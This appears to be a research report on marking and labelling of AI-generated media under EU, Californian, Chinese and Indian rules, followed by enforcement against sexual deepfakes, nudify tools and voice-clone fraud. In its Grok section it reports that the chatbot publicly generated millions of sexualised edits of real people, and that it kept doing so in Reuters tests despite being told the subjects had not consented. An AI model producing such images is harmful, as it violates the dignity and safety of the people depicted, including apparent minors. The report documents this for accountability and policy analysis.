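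According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November. Only 103 of the 266 signed the section for providers, ranging from Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral to Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. Black Forest Labs, the maker of Flux, has signed. xAI, Midjourney, Adobe, Stability AI, ElevenLabs and Alibaba are not on the provider list. Alibaba's Wan models dominate the sexual AI video that researchers have studied. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, but they have to show in some other way that they comply, and can expect more questions from regulators.

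### Deadlines and fines

Deployers have had to label deepfakes since 2 August. Providers have had to mark output from new systems since the same day, but had until 2 December for systems already on the market. According to *Watermarking* (2026), this four-month transition covers only the marking duty. The amending regulation that introduced the transition also banned nudify tools. Nobody has to mark images made before August.

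The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €60,000. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain to the national authorities.

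### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August, with no extra time for existing systems. Indicator reports that it covers generators accessible in the state with at least a million users and requires them to offer a public detector. The threshold exempts the greeting-card firm, but also the smaller nudify sites. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment, AB 853, will require large platforms to check uploads for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip it. Article 50 places no such duty on platforms.

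China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has applied its labelling measures since September 2025. AI generation services must add a visible or audible notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and label the post. If they find no metadata but see other signs of AI, they must tell viewers that the post is suspected to be synthetic. People who post AI content must also declare it, including private individuals, whom the EU exempts.

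India put the main duties on intermediaries when it amended its internet rules in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it and, where technically feasible, embed information that identifies its origin. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. This would cover a careless poster using any generator, including one run at home, if the network's checks can recognise the output.

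### How many generators add a mark

The broadest survey of marking was done before any of the EU's duties applied. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each one for a picture of a PhD student and a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator refused to depict Trump, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They then searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and any watermark they could get a detector for.

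Machine-readable marks appeared in the output of 19 of the 50 generators (38%), though five of the 19 marked only some of their images. The results depended heavily on who ran the generator.

| Kind of generator | Tested | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 |
| An app using another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
| A model or demo running on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
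| An app using an undisclosed model under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

The survey weakens one of the main arguments for marking at the source, which is that small firms automatically pass on the mark of the model they build on. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs used an open-source watermark with some of their models, yet many apps built on those models produced images without it. The argument is stronger when the model's owner adds the mark on its own servers, as OpenAI has done for its API since May 2026.

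Most of the 19 relied on metadata, which is easy to strip, and only eight used an invisible watermark. Enforcement could also be difficult, since only 3 of the 40 providers outside Hugging Face were listed in an EU country. The survey may have missed some watermarks, because a company can use one without publishing a detector.

Marking has probably spread since then, at least among the better-known tools. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular tools for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), and 15 of the files carried a mark that standard checkers could read. The two exceptions came from Luma, which added only a visible logo. But the checkers found both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, the combination the Code calls for, in the output of only three tools: Gemini, Runway and OpenAI's. Some of the others may use watermarks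 that these checkers can't read, as Meta does.

### Whether platforms show a label

Viewers learn what a hidden mark records only when a platform reads it and displays a label. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled only 169 of them. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but none from anyone else's.

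Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran theirs in September, leaving each file up for 24 hours before checking for a label. They tested only videos on YouTube.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
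| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The September sample is too small to rank the platforms, and the researchers posted everything from a single account. The two tests also used different tools. Still, those differences are unlikely to explain all of Instagram's rise.

Incompatible metadata caused many of the failures in March. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, examined them in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). Meta recorded AI origin in an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put it inside Content Credentials. Instagram apparently read only the ordinary field and LinkedIn only the Content Credentials. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret the more complex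 version that Google used. By September, Instagram was labelling files from OpenAI and Google too, so it had presumably started reading more kinds of mark.

Some of the September failures are harder to excuse. OpenAI's files carried ordinary metadata, Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark, but TikTok labelled neither file, and YouTube did not label the video. X labelled nothing from CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company. YouTube did label the Luma video, in which the researchers could find no machine-readable mark. The detection system YouTube introduced in May may explain this.

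A label can also be easy to miss. Across a larger set of posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible. Viewers had to open the post's description to see the rest. The directly visible share was 82% on YouTube and 100% on TikTok and X.

Better detection would also make mistaken labels matter more. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), nine platforms say they look for marks embedded in uploads, but only Pinterest and Vimeo offer an appeal to people whose human-made work is mistakenly labeled as AI. YouTube now lets creators remove labels that its own system applied, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

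### What happens to marks on upload

Before deleting their posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the files again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original marks were gone, and the only ones left were those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers could still read.

The loss matters most when people repost. Suppose someone makes a fake flood picture with ChatGPT and posts it on X, and X labels it. If somebody else downloads the picture and posts it on TikTok, the label doesn't carry over, and X has probably stripped the metadata. The watermark is still in the pixels, but TikTok says it looks for Content Credentials and for signs of its own AI effects, so it may well show the picture without a label. The EU's election guidelines recommend that labels stay with content when people reshare it.

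TikTok handles its own labels better. Files downloaded from it consistently carried a record of any label TikTok had added, so another platform could read it. Some downloads from YouTube also carried Content Credentials. Both examples suggest that whether marks are preserved depends more on platforms' priorities than on technology. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they wanted to.

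### Deepfakes that other people posted

Files that researchers make themselves are easier to label than most. Indicator's March audit used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all promised to mark their output, and nobody tried to remove the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested more tools, but these were also popular ones run by companies. Neither audit included a nudify site or an open model on a home computer. The results are therefore roughly the best that labelling could achieve in 2026, and the labelling rate is almost certainly lower for files made by people trying to deceive.

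Rijsbosch and colleagues also looked at posts by other people, which is a harder test. At the end of August they collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for 20 keywords, 15 on subjects such as war, floods and elections and five on AI itself. They examined 500 of the posts by hand, using the Commission's definition of a deepfake. Among the 400 posts from the risk-related keywords they found 43 deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had a label from the platform. Across the whole sample, the deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

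With only 43 cases, the true rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 47% from chance alone. The researchers also counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. The platform had added an AI label to five posts where they had found no clear signs. They couldn't tell which tools had made the unlabelled deepfakes, or whether somebody had removed a mark.

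Labels were much more common on posts found by searching for words such as "aigenerated", as one would expect if labels mostly reach honest makers' work, since people who put such a word in a caption aren't hiding their use of AI. Creators had applied about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, the only platforms where the researchers could tell who applied them.

### Whether people can check for themselves

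When a platform shows no label, a suspicious viewer can still upload the file to a detector, if the generator's maker offers one. In August 2026, ten days after the California law took effect, Indicator published a review, conducted with WITNESS, of 13 large providers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that identified every test image from its own company's generator.

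Indicator described the missing detectors as an apparent breach of current legal obligations. That is a fair reading of California law, but EU law gave existing systems until December to comply. All the audits described here took place before that deadline, so none of them measures compliance with the full EU duty.

These were also the companies best able to comply, since Indicator chose providers large enough for California's law to cover. A firm with 50,000 users can rely on a detector run by the company whose model it uses, but only if the firm's images carry that company's mark, and the 2025 figures show that such marks were often missing.

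Voice is the least tested part of the system. The platform audits covered images and video, and Rijsbosch and colleagues left out YouTube's labels for synthetic sound. Platforms also have no screen on which to label a cloned voice in a phone call.

### Signed photographs in the news

Content Credentials on genuine photographs are even rarer than marks on AI images. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly check of pictures on news websites, analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers on 1 November and found Content Credentials on about 40 of them (0.54%).

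Even that figure probably overstates how many genuine news photographs carry a signature. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 15 of 6,845 images had Content Credentials in July. OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and the online design service Canva two. The other four were on IPTC's own website. None of the 15 was signed by a camera maker or a news organisation. One failed the check because somebody had changed the file after signing, and another because its certificate had expired.

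IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that the crawler takes only the main picture from up to 20 recent articles per publisher. It doesn't cover social networks, where many people see the news. When a record is missing, it is also hard to tell whether the publisher stripped it or the photographer never attached one. But the main picture is the most likely to come from an agency with its metadata intact, so the true share across all the pictures on these sites is probably no higher.

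Signatures are therefore still far too rare for a missing one to count against a news picture.

IPTC's figures also show that publishers can fix the problem. None of the USA Today images in a 2019 study by another organisation carried credit information, but between 74% and 95% did in IPTC's 2026 runs. However, over the first four of those runs, 18 publishers went from some metadata to none, while only nine went from none to some.

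### Testing the whole chain

Article 50 doesn't require anyone to test marks by a shared method or submit them to an independent audit, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Under the Code, providers can rely on their own documented tests until common benchmarks exist, although regulators can review the results. Platforms also publish little about their labelling, and the EU's public database of moderation decisions can't be filtered for labels on the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied.

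The audits allow only a rough estimate of how often viewers see a label. In the September test, platforms labelled about 65% of the uploads that carried a machine-readable mark. The figures below combine that rate with the share of generators that added marks in 2025.

| Kind of generator | Share adding marks in 2025 | Rough share of files that would get a label |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own product | 80% | 52% |
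| An app using another company's model | 40% | 26% |
| A model on Hugging Face, or an app with an undisclosed model | 20% | 13% |

Both parts of the calculation are uncertain. More generators add marks now than in 2025, and platforms may read a small app's marks less often than a famous company's. People who want to deceive will also remove some marks before posting. The table has no row for models that people run at home, because nobody has measured them.

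A proper test would use files from big companies' generators, small apps, voice-cloning services, complete open-source systems and fine-tuned models on home computers, in proportion to how much people use each. Researchers would post each file on the main platforms from ordinary accounts, look for a label as a viewer would, then download the file, post it somewhere else and look again. At each step they would record whether the mark was still there and whether a public detector could find it. They would also post genuine photographs to count how many wrongly get an AI label.

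Estimating the labelling rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 files for each kind of source. Five kinds of source and four platforms would require about 1,900 files and 7,700 uploads, not counting the genuine photographs or the second round. A university team could manage that if the platforms allowed it, and a regulator has more power to insist. The results should be reported separately for each kind of source, because an average would mostly reflect the big companies. If half the files from small apps reached viewers with a label, supporters could fairly say that marking at the source covers people who have never heard of the practice. If hardly any did, viewers would mainly see labels on files from a handful of well-known generators. The first round should happen soon enough to show what the December deadline changed.

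## Enforcement against sexual deepfakes

Marking rules do little for a woman whose classmates already know that the nude picture of her is fake. She needs somebody to stop the person who made it, close the site that shows it, or shut down the tool that produced it. Authorities have tried all three. Police can find small-scale makers, sometimes within days, but there have been very few cases compared with the number of people who say they have been targeted.

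### People who publish fakes

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who worked alone, was the first person convicted under the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to the Justice Department, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. Peter Beck of the newsletter Court Watch reports that the case began in early 2025, when a woman Strahler had dated went to the police in Hilliard, Ohio, after almost two weeks of threats and sexual images, some real and some AI-made. Strahler was meanwhile posing as a sympathetic friend.

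Officers found him easily and questioned him two days after she reported it. They arrested him for a municipal offence after he admitted sending the messages, and an order of protection barred him from contacting her. Despite this first penalty, he started again about three months later, this time with her colleagues. A search of his phone showed that he was also targeting two other women he had dated.

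He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. His devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. His sentence is a poor guide to the penalty in an ordinary deepfake case. Beck lists four counts, and the only one under the TAKE IT DOWN Act carries at most two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years must rest on the other crimes.

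In two more federal cases, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged a 51-year-old man from New Jersey and a 20-year-old man from Texas on 20 May 2026. Both are presumed innocent. According to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the older man posted at least 360 albums of fakes depicting about 90 women, which drew millions of views. The younger man allegedly posted about 113 albums depicting some 50 women, including private individuals. Beck reports that one of his albums appeared to start from graduation pictures in a high school yearbook.

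The FBI linked the New Jersey man to his account by comparing its profile picture with his driver's licence records. Because he used a picture of his own face, his case is weak evidence of how well the authorities would do against someone more careful.

By July 2026, 14 months after the Act became law, Beck knew of three people whom federal prosecutors had charged under it. He thinks the law has been useful against the most prolific and persistent offenders, but has doubts about how well it will work against a single ex-boyfriend or classmate. Experts who spoke to Michigan Public for *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that such prosecutions are getting harder.

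Older laws on child abuse images go further than the new Act because they punish possession. In September a Utah man received five years after police found digitally altered sexual images of children on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (2026). The federal crime for fakes of adults applies only once they are published. *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (OpDeathEaters, 2026), a piece for an activist news site, describes how Molly Kelley, a Minnesota law student, learnt that a family friend had made sexual fakes of her and about 80 other women. As far as she knew, he had broken no law.

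The same article covers the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue in federal court. The Senate passed it without opposition in January 2026, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote by late November, and the bill will lapse on 3 January. It would most help victims who already know who made the fake, as Kelley did.

### South Korea's crackdown

South Korea has arrested far more people. Its National Police Agency recorded 180 cases of deepfake sex crime in 2023, 1,202 in 2024, and more than 1,500 in the twelve months to October 2025. Police arrested 682 people in 2024, and 548 of them were teenagers, including 104 under 14, who are too young for criminal punishment under Korean law.

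Part of the 2024 jump in the police figures must reflect increased reporting. That August, Korean newspapers exposed networks of Telegram chat groups in which users swapped fakes of classmates, teachers and fellow soldiers, and police urged victims to come forward. In September parliament made it a crime to possess or watch such fakes, with up to three years in prison, and raised the maximum sentence for making them to seven years. The police figures therefore don't show how many more fakes people made in 2024 than in 2023.

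The arrests show that the law can reach small makers. South Korea has about 52 million people, so it made roughly 13 arrests per million. At that rate the United States would make about 4,500 a year. Three federal defendants in 14 months is a tiny fraction of that, although the federal count leaves out cases in state and juvenile courts. Many of the Korean offenders were pupils whose victims went to the same school. Such makers have no company or public identity, but their victims can often guess who they are.

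Mass arrests of teenagers are an uncomfortable result, however. A 13-year-old who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate has done real harm, but a criminal record may be the wrong response. Prosecution also begins after the pictures have spread around the school.

### Closing sites

Law enforcement can act against a website without knowing who runs it. On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office used a court order to take control of the domain names of 12 sites that sold sexual deepfakes. According to *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), the sites used photos and videos of about 1,200 real people, overwhelmingly women and mostly public figures. The office called this the largest known seizure of its kind.

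Lane (2026) reported in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, for the New York news site Gothamist, that all 12 seizures came from a single complaint. One survivor told prosecutors that images of her were on a site. Nobody had been able to act for the other 1,200 or so people pictured as a group, and many of them may not have known about the images. No one has been charged so far. The seizures rely on a state law that makes publishing such images a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. District Attorney Alvin Bragg said that many more sites exist and that he was interested in the companies that host the content.

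Seizing a domain takes away a site's address but may not delete its files, so an operator who still has them can repost them at a new address. The office says it will watch for that.

In June, the US Justice Department used the TAKE IT DOWN Act to seize two domains that hosted sexual deepfakes. Italian police had noticed the sites and passed evidence to France, where police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on 10 June as a suspected administrator. According to TechSpot, French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos depicting 14,000 people on the main site, along with 200,000 user accounts. Closing the sites took police in at least three countries, and they announced one arrest. Some of the account holders presumably posted the fakes, and others may have saved copies.

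The best-known site of this type, MrDeepfakes, ran from 2018 until May 2025. WUSF's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reported that a message on the site said "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that data loss had made it impossible to continue. Supporters of acting on intermediaries recommend this kind of pressure, in which a supplier cuts off a site.

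MrDeepfakes' closure didn't end the supply. A year later, the site that the French investigated was drawing 4 million views a month, and the 12 Manhattan sites were still selling videos. In early 2026, Cui and colleagues gathered more than 24,000 sexual fakes from one message board in 41 days. This doesn't show that MrDeepfakes' users moved to these sites, some of which may have existed before it closed, but anyone who wanted such material in 2026 could find it. The closure probably most hurt makers who had built an audience or an income on MrDeepfakes, since those are harder to move than files.

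### Tools and their sellers

On 20 May 2026, the day after the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal duty took effect, the FTC wrote to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. It warned that they appeared to be breaking the Act and could face civil penalties.

According to the letters, the companies gave victims no way to request removal of images on their platforms. This requirement is hard to apply to a nudify tool, which may publish nothing that a victim could report. The FTC (2026) relies on a clause covering services that regularly publish, host or "make available" nonconsensual intimate images. If a court accepted that reading, the companies would have to add a request form and respond to requests within 48 hours, but this law would not stop them from selling fake nudes.

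The letters asked each company to reply within 48 hours but made no formal finding that anyone broke the law. In September the FTC was still inviting victims to report platforms that ignored them (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). There is no clear public sign that it has sued any of the 12 companies. Some may have closed or complied without a lawsuit, in which case the FTC could strengthen its threat by publishing the results.

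San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, and the case later grew. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2024) that the case would be difficult because so many defendants were abroad. She thought the city might still win by default if they ignored the suit, then use court orders to make domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors cut the sites off.

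Pfefferkorn has proved partly right. By June 2025 ten sites were offline or blocked in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office, and a settlement had brought a $100,000 penalty. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports an update from Chiu in February 2026. The city had served eight defendants, two had settled, and it expected default judgments against at least three. Eighteen months after filing, it was still trying to serve one defendant. Eleven sites had closed, "at least in California", so some may still have been serving customers elsewhere.

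Chiu said that victims had found almost no legal recourse, partly because it is nearly impossible to work out which website made a given image. A city can avoid this problem because it sues over the service itself and doesn't have to link the site to a particular woman's picture. He also said he was surprised that nobody had gone after these sites before.

In July 2026, Chiu demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 face-swapping and nudify apps within 28 days and cut ties with the developers. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) explains that the demands concern the companies' payment systems, not their content moderation. Apple and Google take a share of what app users pay, so they can less easily present themselves as bystanders.

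In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company in Hong Kong to stop it advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram, saying the company had repeatedly evaded its advert reviews. The suit was a sensible step against one persistent advertiser, but nudify adverts kept running on Meta's platforms. Indicator had found more than 25,000 of them by the time it published its review of 2025, including thousands that ran in the autumn after Meta sued. Meta can reject an advert in seconds, so a lawsuit looks like a weak substitute for better reviewing.

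Traffic didn't fall either. Indicator found that the main address of one much-reported nudify tool drew 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average in the six months to May. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, followed nudify services from August 2025 to March 2026. Its report *Don't Look at This Photograph* calls them "tenacious and adaptive" in the face of regulation and moderation. Of the 181 nudify sites ISD found, it could open 163 in Britain on 1 April 2026, and only two of those checked that users were adults. The 18 it couldn't open may have blocked British visitors or been offline that day.

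### Grok

The largest single episode involved an easily identifiable company and began at the end of December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to undress people in photos that others had posted. Grok replied in public with the edited pictures.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, and it didn't look at the requests, so some of the images may have shown invented people or the users themselves. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, also puts the number in the millions. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million were edits of real people who hadn't agreed, that would match the 300,000 images on the site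 that police closed in June.

Regulators reacted within days, though they differed in what they could do:

- *Britain.* Ofcom, the media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. But Ofcom said it couldn't investigate images that people made with the separate Grok app, because of how the Act treats chatbots.
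- *The EU.* The Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents about Grok, and opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.
- *The United States.* The 48-hour removal duty was still four months away, so the quickest response came from California. Its attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered xAI two days later to stop.

Indonesia and Malaysia went further and blocked Grok altogether on 10 and 11 January, then restored access some weeks later.

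On 9 January X limited image editing to paying subscribers, but free users could easily get round the restriction. On 14 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The timing suggests that the regulators' threats worked, although the bad publicity and the two national bans must have mattered too.

The fix was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok at the end of January with photos of themselves and colleagues, it produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 requests, even though they had told it that the people pictured had not consented. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in early February, and Britain's data protection regulator opened its own inquiry.

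Companies that are easy to find also have the lawyers to go to court. In July, xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who thinks Grok's behaviour deserves contempt, agrees that the law is far too broad. Beck reports that X sued a Grok user the same month for misusing the chatbot, after police had arrested him over the exploitation of minors. A fly-by-night nudify seller would file neither kind of suit, and would instead ignore the law and wait to see whether anyone enforced it.

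### How long a remedy takes

These cases started in different ways and ended in different remedies, so the times below are only a rough comparison.

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | Flood of images begins, end of December 2025 | X says it has blocked edits of real people, 14 January 2026 | About two and a half weeks |
| Texas schoolgirl's images on Snapchat | She starts trying to get them removed | Removal | Eight and a half months |
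| San Francisco's lawsuit | Filing, August 2024 | Ten sites offline or blocked in California, June 2025 | Ten months |
| Strahler | First report to police, about January 2025 | Prison sentence, September 2026 | About 20 months |
| MrDeepfakes | Site opens, 2018 | Supplier drops it, May 2025 | Seven years |

Nobody had to trace Grok's operator, which could change what the model did for every user on the same day and had to worry about advertisers, regulators and a famous owner. Enforcement against anonymous sites took between ten months and seven years, and the slowest part of San Francisco's case was finding defendants to serve.

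The Texas case shows that an identifiable company can still be slow to act. Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate made fake nudes of her, told Congress that it took eight and a half months to get them off Snapchat, according to OpDeathEaters. Snapchat's owner was as easy to find as xAI, but Berry's images hadn't made headlines around the world, and no law then required the company to remove them within 48 hours. Identifiable companies move quickly when they face a deadline or a scandal, and a single schoolgirl's case usually doesn't cause a scandal.

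The speed of a response also has to be weighed against the damage done before it. Grok may have produced 3 million images before X acted, while the Manhattan sites had used pictures of about 1,200 people. A large hosted service can do more harm in two weeks than a small site does in years, even if it can then stop most of it in a day.

### Cases and victims

A UNICEF-commissioned survey found that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said somebody had targeted them with a deepfake nude. In some of those countries, the share was 1 child in 25. Mantzarlis writes that surveys put the share of American teenagers at about 6%. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, so that would be about 1.3 million victims.

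Nobody knows how many people made those pictures. If each maker targeted ten teenagers, which is a guess, there would be 130,000 makers. If state and juvenile courts had dealt with a thousand of them, in addition to the three federal defendants, fewer than 1 in 100 makers would have faced a case. If each maker targeted fewer than ten teenagers, that share would be even smaller.

Fame and staff don't seem to protect people either. Paris Hilton, who campaigns for the DEFIANCE Act, said in November that her team had found sexual deepfakes of 83 of the 156 women it counted in Congress. In December 2024, a research group had identified 25 congresswomen in such deepfakes by checking 11 websites. The two counts probably used different methods, so the number may not have tripled. Even the lower count was about one congresswoman in six.

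These figures can't show that the laws deter nobody. A boy who decides against making a fake because a classmate was arrested leaves no record. Arrests may rise because of more crime, more reporting or more police work, and South Korea's increase reflected an unknown mixture of these. Visits to nudify sites rose during San Francisco's lawsuit, but they might have risen faster without it. The surveys mostly measure whether someone has ever been the target of a fake, and that number can only rise as the same people get older, even if the abuse slows down.

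Enforcement so far may have had little deterrent effect. Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Strahler's 15-year sentence made headlines, but a teenager who has never heard of anyone his age getting into trouble will probably discount it. South Korea may be a better test of deterrence, since a pupil there is much more likely to know of an arrest.

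### Asking victims before and after

To find out whether the law is enforced against small makers, researchers could follow a few hundred people who report a sexual deepfake to the police, a school or a helpline. After two years they would record whether anyone had identified the maker, whether the maker had been penalized, and whether new fakes of the victim had appeared. They would analyze victims who suspected someone from the start separately from those who had no idea who was responsible, because the cases so far suggest that the results would be very different.

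That study would miss everyone who never reports anything, and it wouldn't measure deterrence. For that, researchers would have to put the same question to random samples of teenagers in places with and without a new law, before and after it takes effect: has anyone made a sexual fake of you in the past 12 months? The estimated effect is

(change where the law applies) − (change where it doesn't).

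If the share of victims fell from 4% to 3% in EU countries and stayed at 4% in similar countries outside, the law would have prevented about a quarter of the cases, assuming that the trends would otherwise have been the same. Reliably detecting a drop that small takes about 11,000 teenagers in each group, both before and after the law, or some 45,000 interviews in all. That is a large survey but not unusual for governments, and UNICEF has already asked a similar question in 11 countries. The EU's ban on nudify tools began on 2 December, so a survey in early 2027 could still cover 2026 and provide a baseline that the ban had hardly affected.

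## Enforcement against voice clones and impersonation

People who lose money to a cloned voice or a fake endorsement have usually dealt with strangers, who may be in another country, whereas victims of sexual deepfakes can often guess who made them. The defendants in these fraud cases are also more varied, from phone carriers to software start-ups. Some have settled, while others have ignored every order against them.

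### The fake Biden call

The calls that imitated President Biden are still the best-documented case. They went out on 21 January 2024, and by 29 February the FCC and New Hampshire's justice department were interviewing Steve Kramer, the consultant behind them. He was easy to find because the phone companies knew who their client was, and his father had used Venmo, a payment app, to pay the street magician who made the recording.

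Kramer took more care to mislead voters than to hide. He told the calling firm to display the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. He had found the number in public election filings. According to the FCC, he wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one.

The FCC based its $6 million fine against Kramer on the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a misleading number in order to defraud or cause harm. The Act would not have covered him if he had displayed his own number, however good the voice imitation was. Cooley's *FCC proposes big fines for robocall violations* (2024) points out that neither fine the agency proposed in the case depended on the AI voice. A separate law restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and 18 days after Kramer's calls the FCC confirmed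 that this law covers AI voices.

The other fine concerned Lingo Telecom, the carrier. Under STIR/SHAKEN, a provenance system for phone numbers, American carriers sign a statement about each call that records how well they have checked the caller's right to use the number. The FCC accused Lingo of breaking the rules on these statements and sought $2 million. In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, as WBUR (2024) reported. As with Content Credentials, a valid signature is only as reliable as the signer's own checks.

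New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer had admitted arranging the calls but said he meant them as a warning about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. Juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear whether he would have been convicted over an ordinary primary.

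The League of Women Voters and three voters who got the call sued Kramer, Lingo and two calling firms. Lingo and the calling firms settled. Kramer never appeared, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and barred him from making such calls again anywhere in the country. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), each voter was entitled to $500 under federal phone law and $2,000 under two state election laws, and the court tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. None of the three had believed the call, and all of them had voted. At $7,500 for every call in the campaign, Kramer would have owed about $72 million, but only three recipients sued.

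Kramer says he will pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Only his refusal to pay the voters defies a court order. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that an FCC fine isn't binding until the Justice Department wins a trial, in which the agency's factual findings carry no weight. The Supreme Court relied on this in June 2026 when it upheld the FCC's system of fines. An unpaid fine doesn't accrue interest. The department has five years to sue, so its deadline in Kramer's case is the end of September 2029.

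The FCC referred the Kramer case to the Justice Department in December 2024. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) lists ten such referrals since 2018 and no fines collected under this part of the law in 2024. The trade site Commsrisk counted no fines collected since the start of 2022. The department can win these cases. In September 2021 it sued Scott Rhodes, eight months after the FCC had fined him for spoofed calls, and a court eventually ordered him to pay the full $9.9 million. Two years after Kramer's referral, there is no clear public sign that the department has sued him.

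Almost three years after the calls, the phone company's $1 million is the largest sum anyone is known to have agreed to pay. The FCC may also relax its limits on political robocalls, including those with AI voices. In October 2026 it was considering a conservative group's request to do so, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

### The prime minister's investment tips

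In Canada, criminals have used the face and voice of Prime Minister Mark Carney to sell fake investments. Judy Skene, an 86-year-old from Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, told CTV News that in the summer of 2025 she saw a Facebook advert in which Carney appeared to say the Bank of Canada would back a $350 investment. A caller then told her the money had tripled. Over the next few months she invested everything she had, including $300,000 borrowed against her home, and lost about $900,000.

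Deborah Friesen, from Acton in the same province, lost $13,000 after watching a similar video. A man then phoned her every day for months before asking for anything, and she lost another $70,000. "He talked to me like he was my best friend," she said in CP24's *‘I couldn’t stop crying’* (2026).

The deepfake only started these frauds, but people on the phone took most of the money. A label on the video might have put either woman off, but no label would have appeared on the calls that followed. The platform that was paid to show the advert is the most obvious company to hold responsible. Mohit Rajhans, a media consultant, told CTV News that platforms should be accountable because they make money from such adverts.

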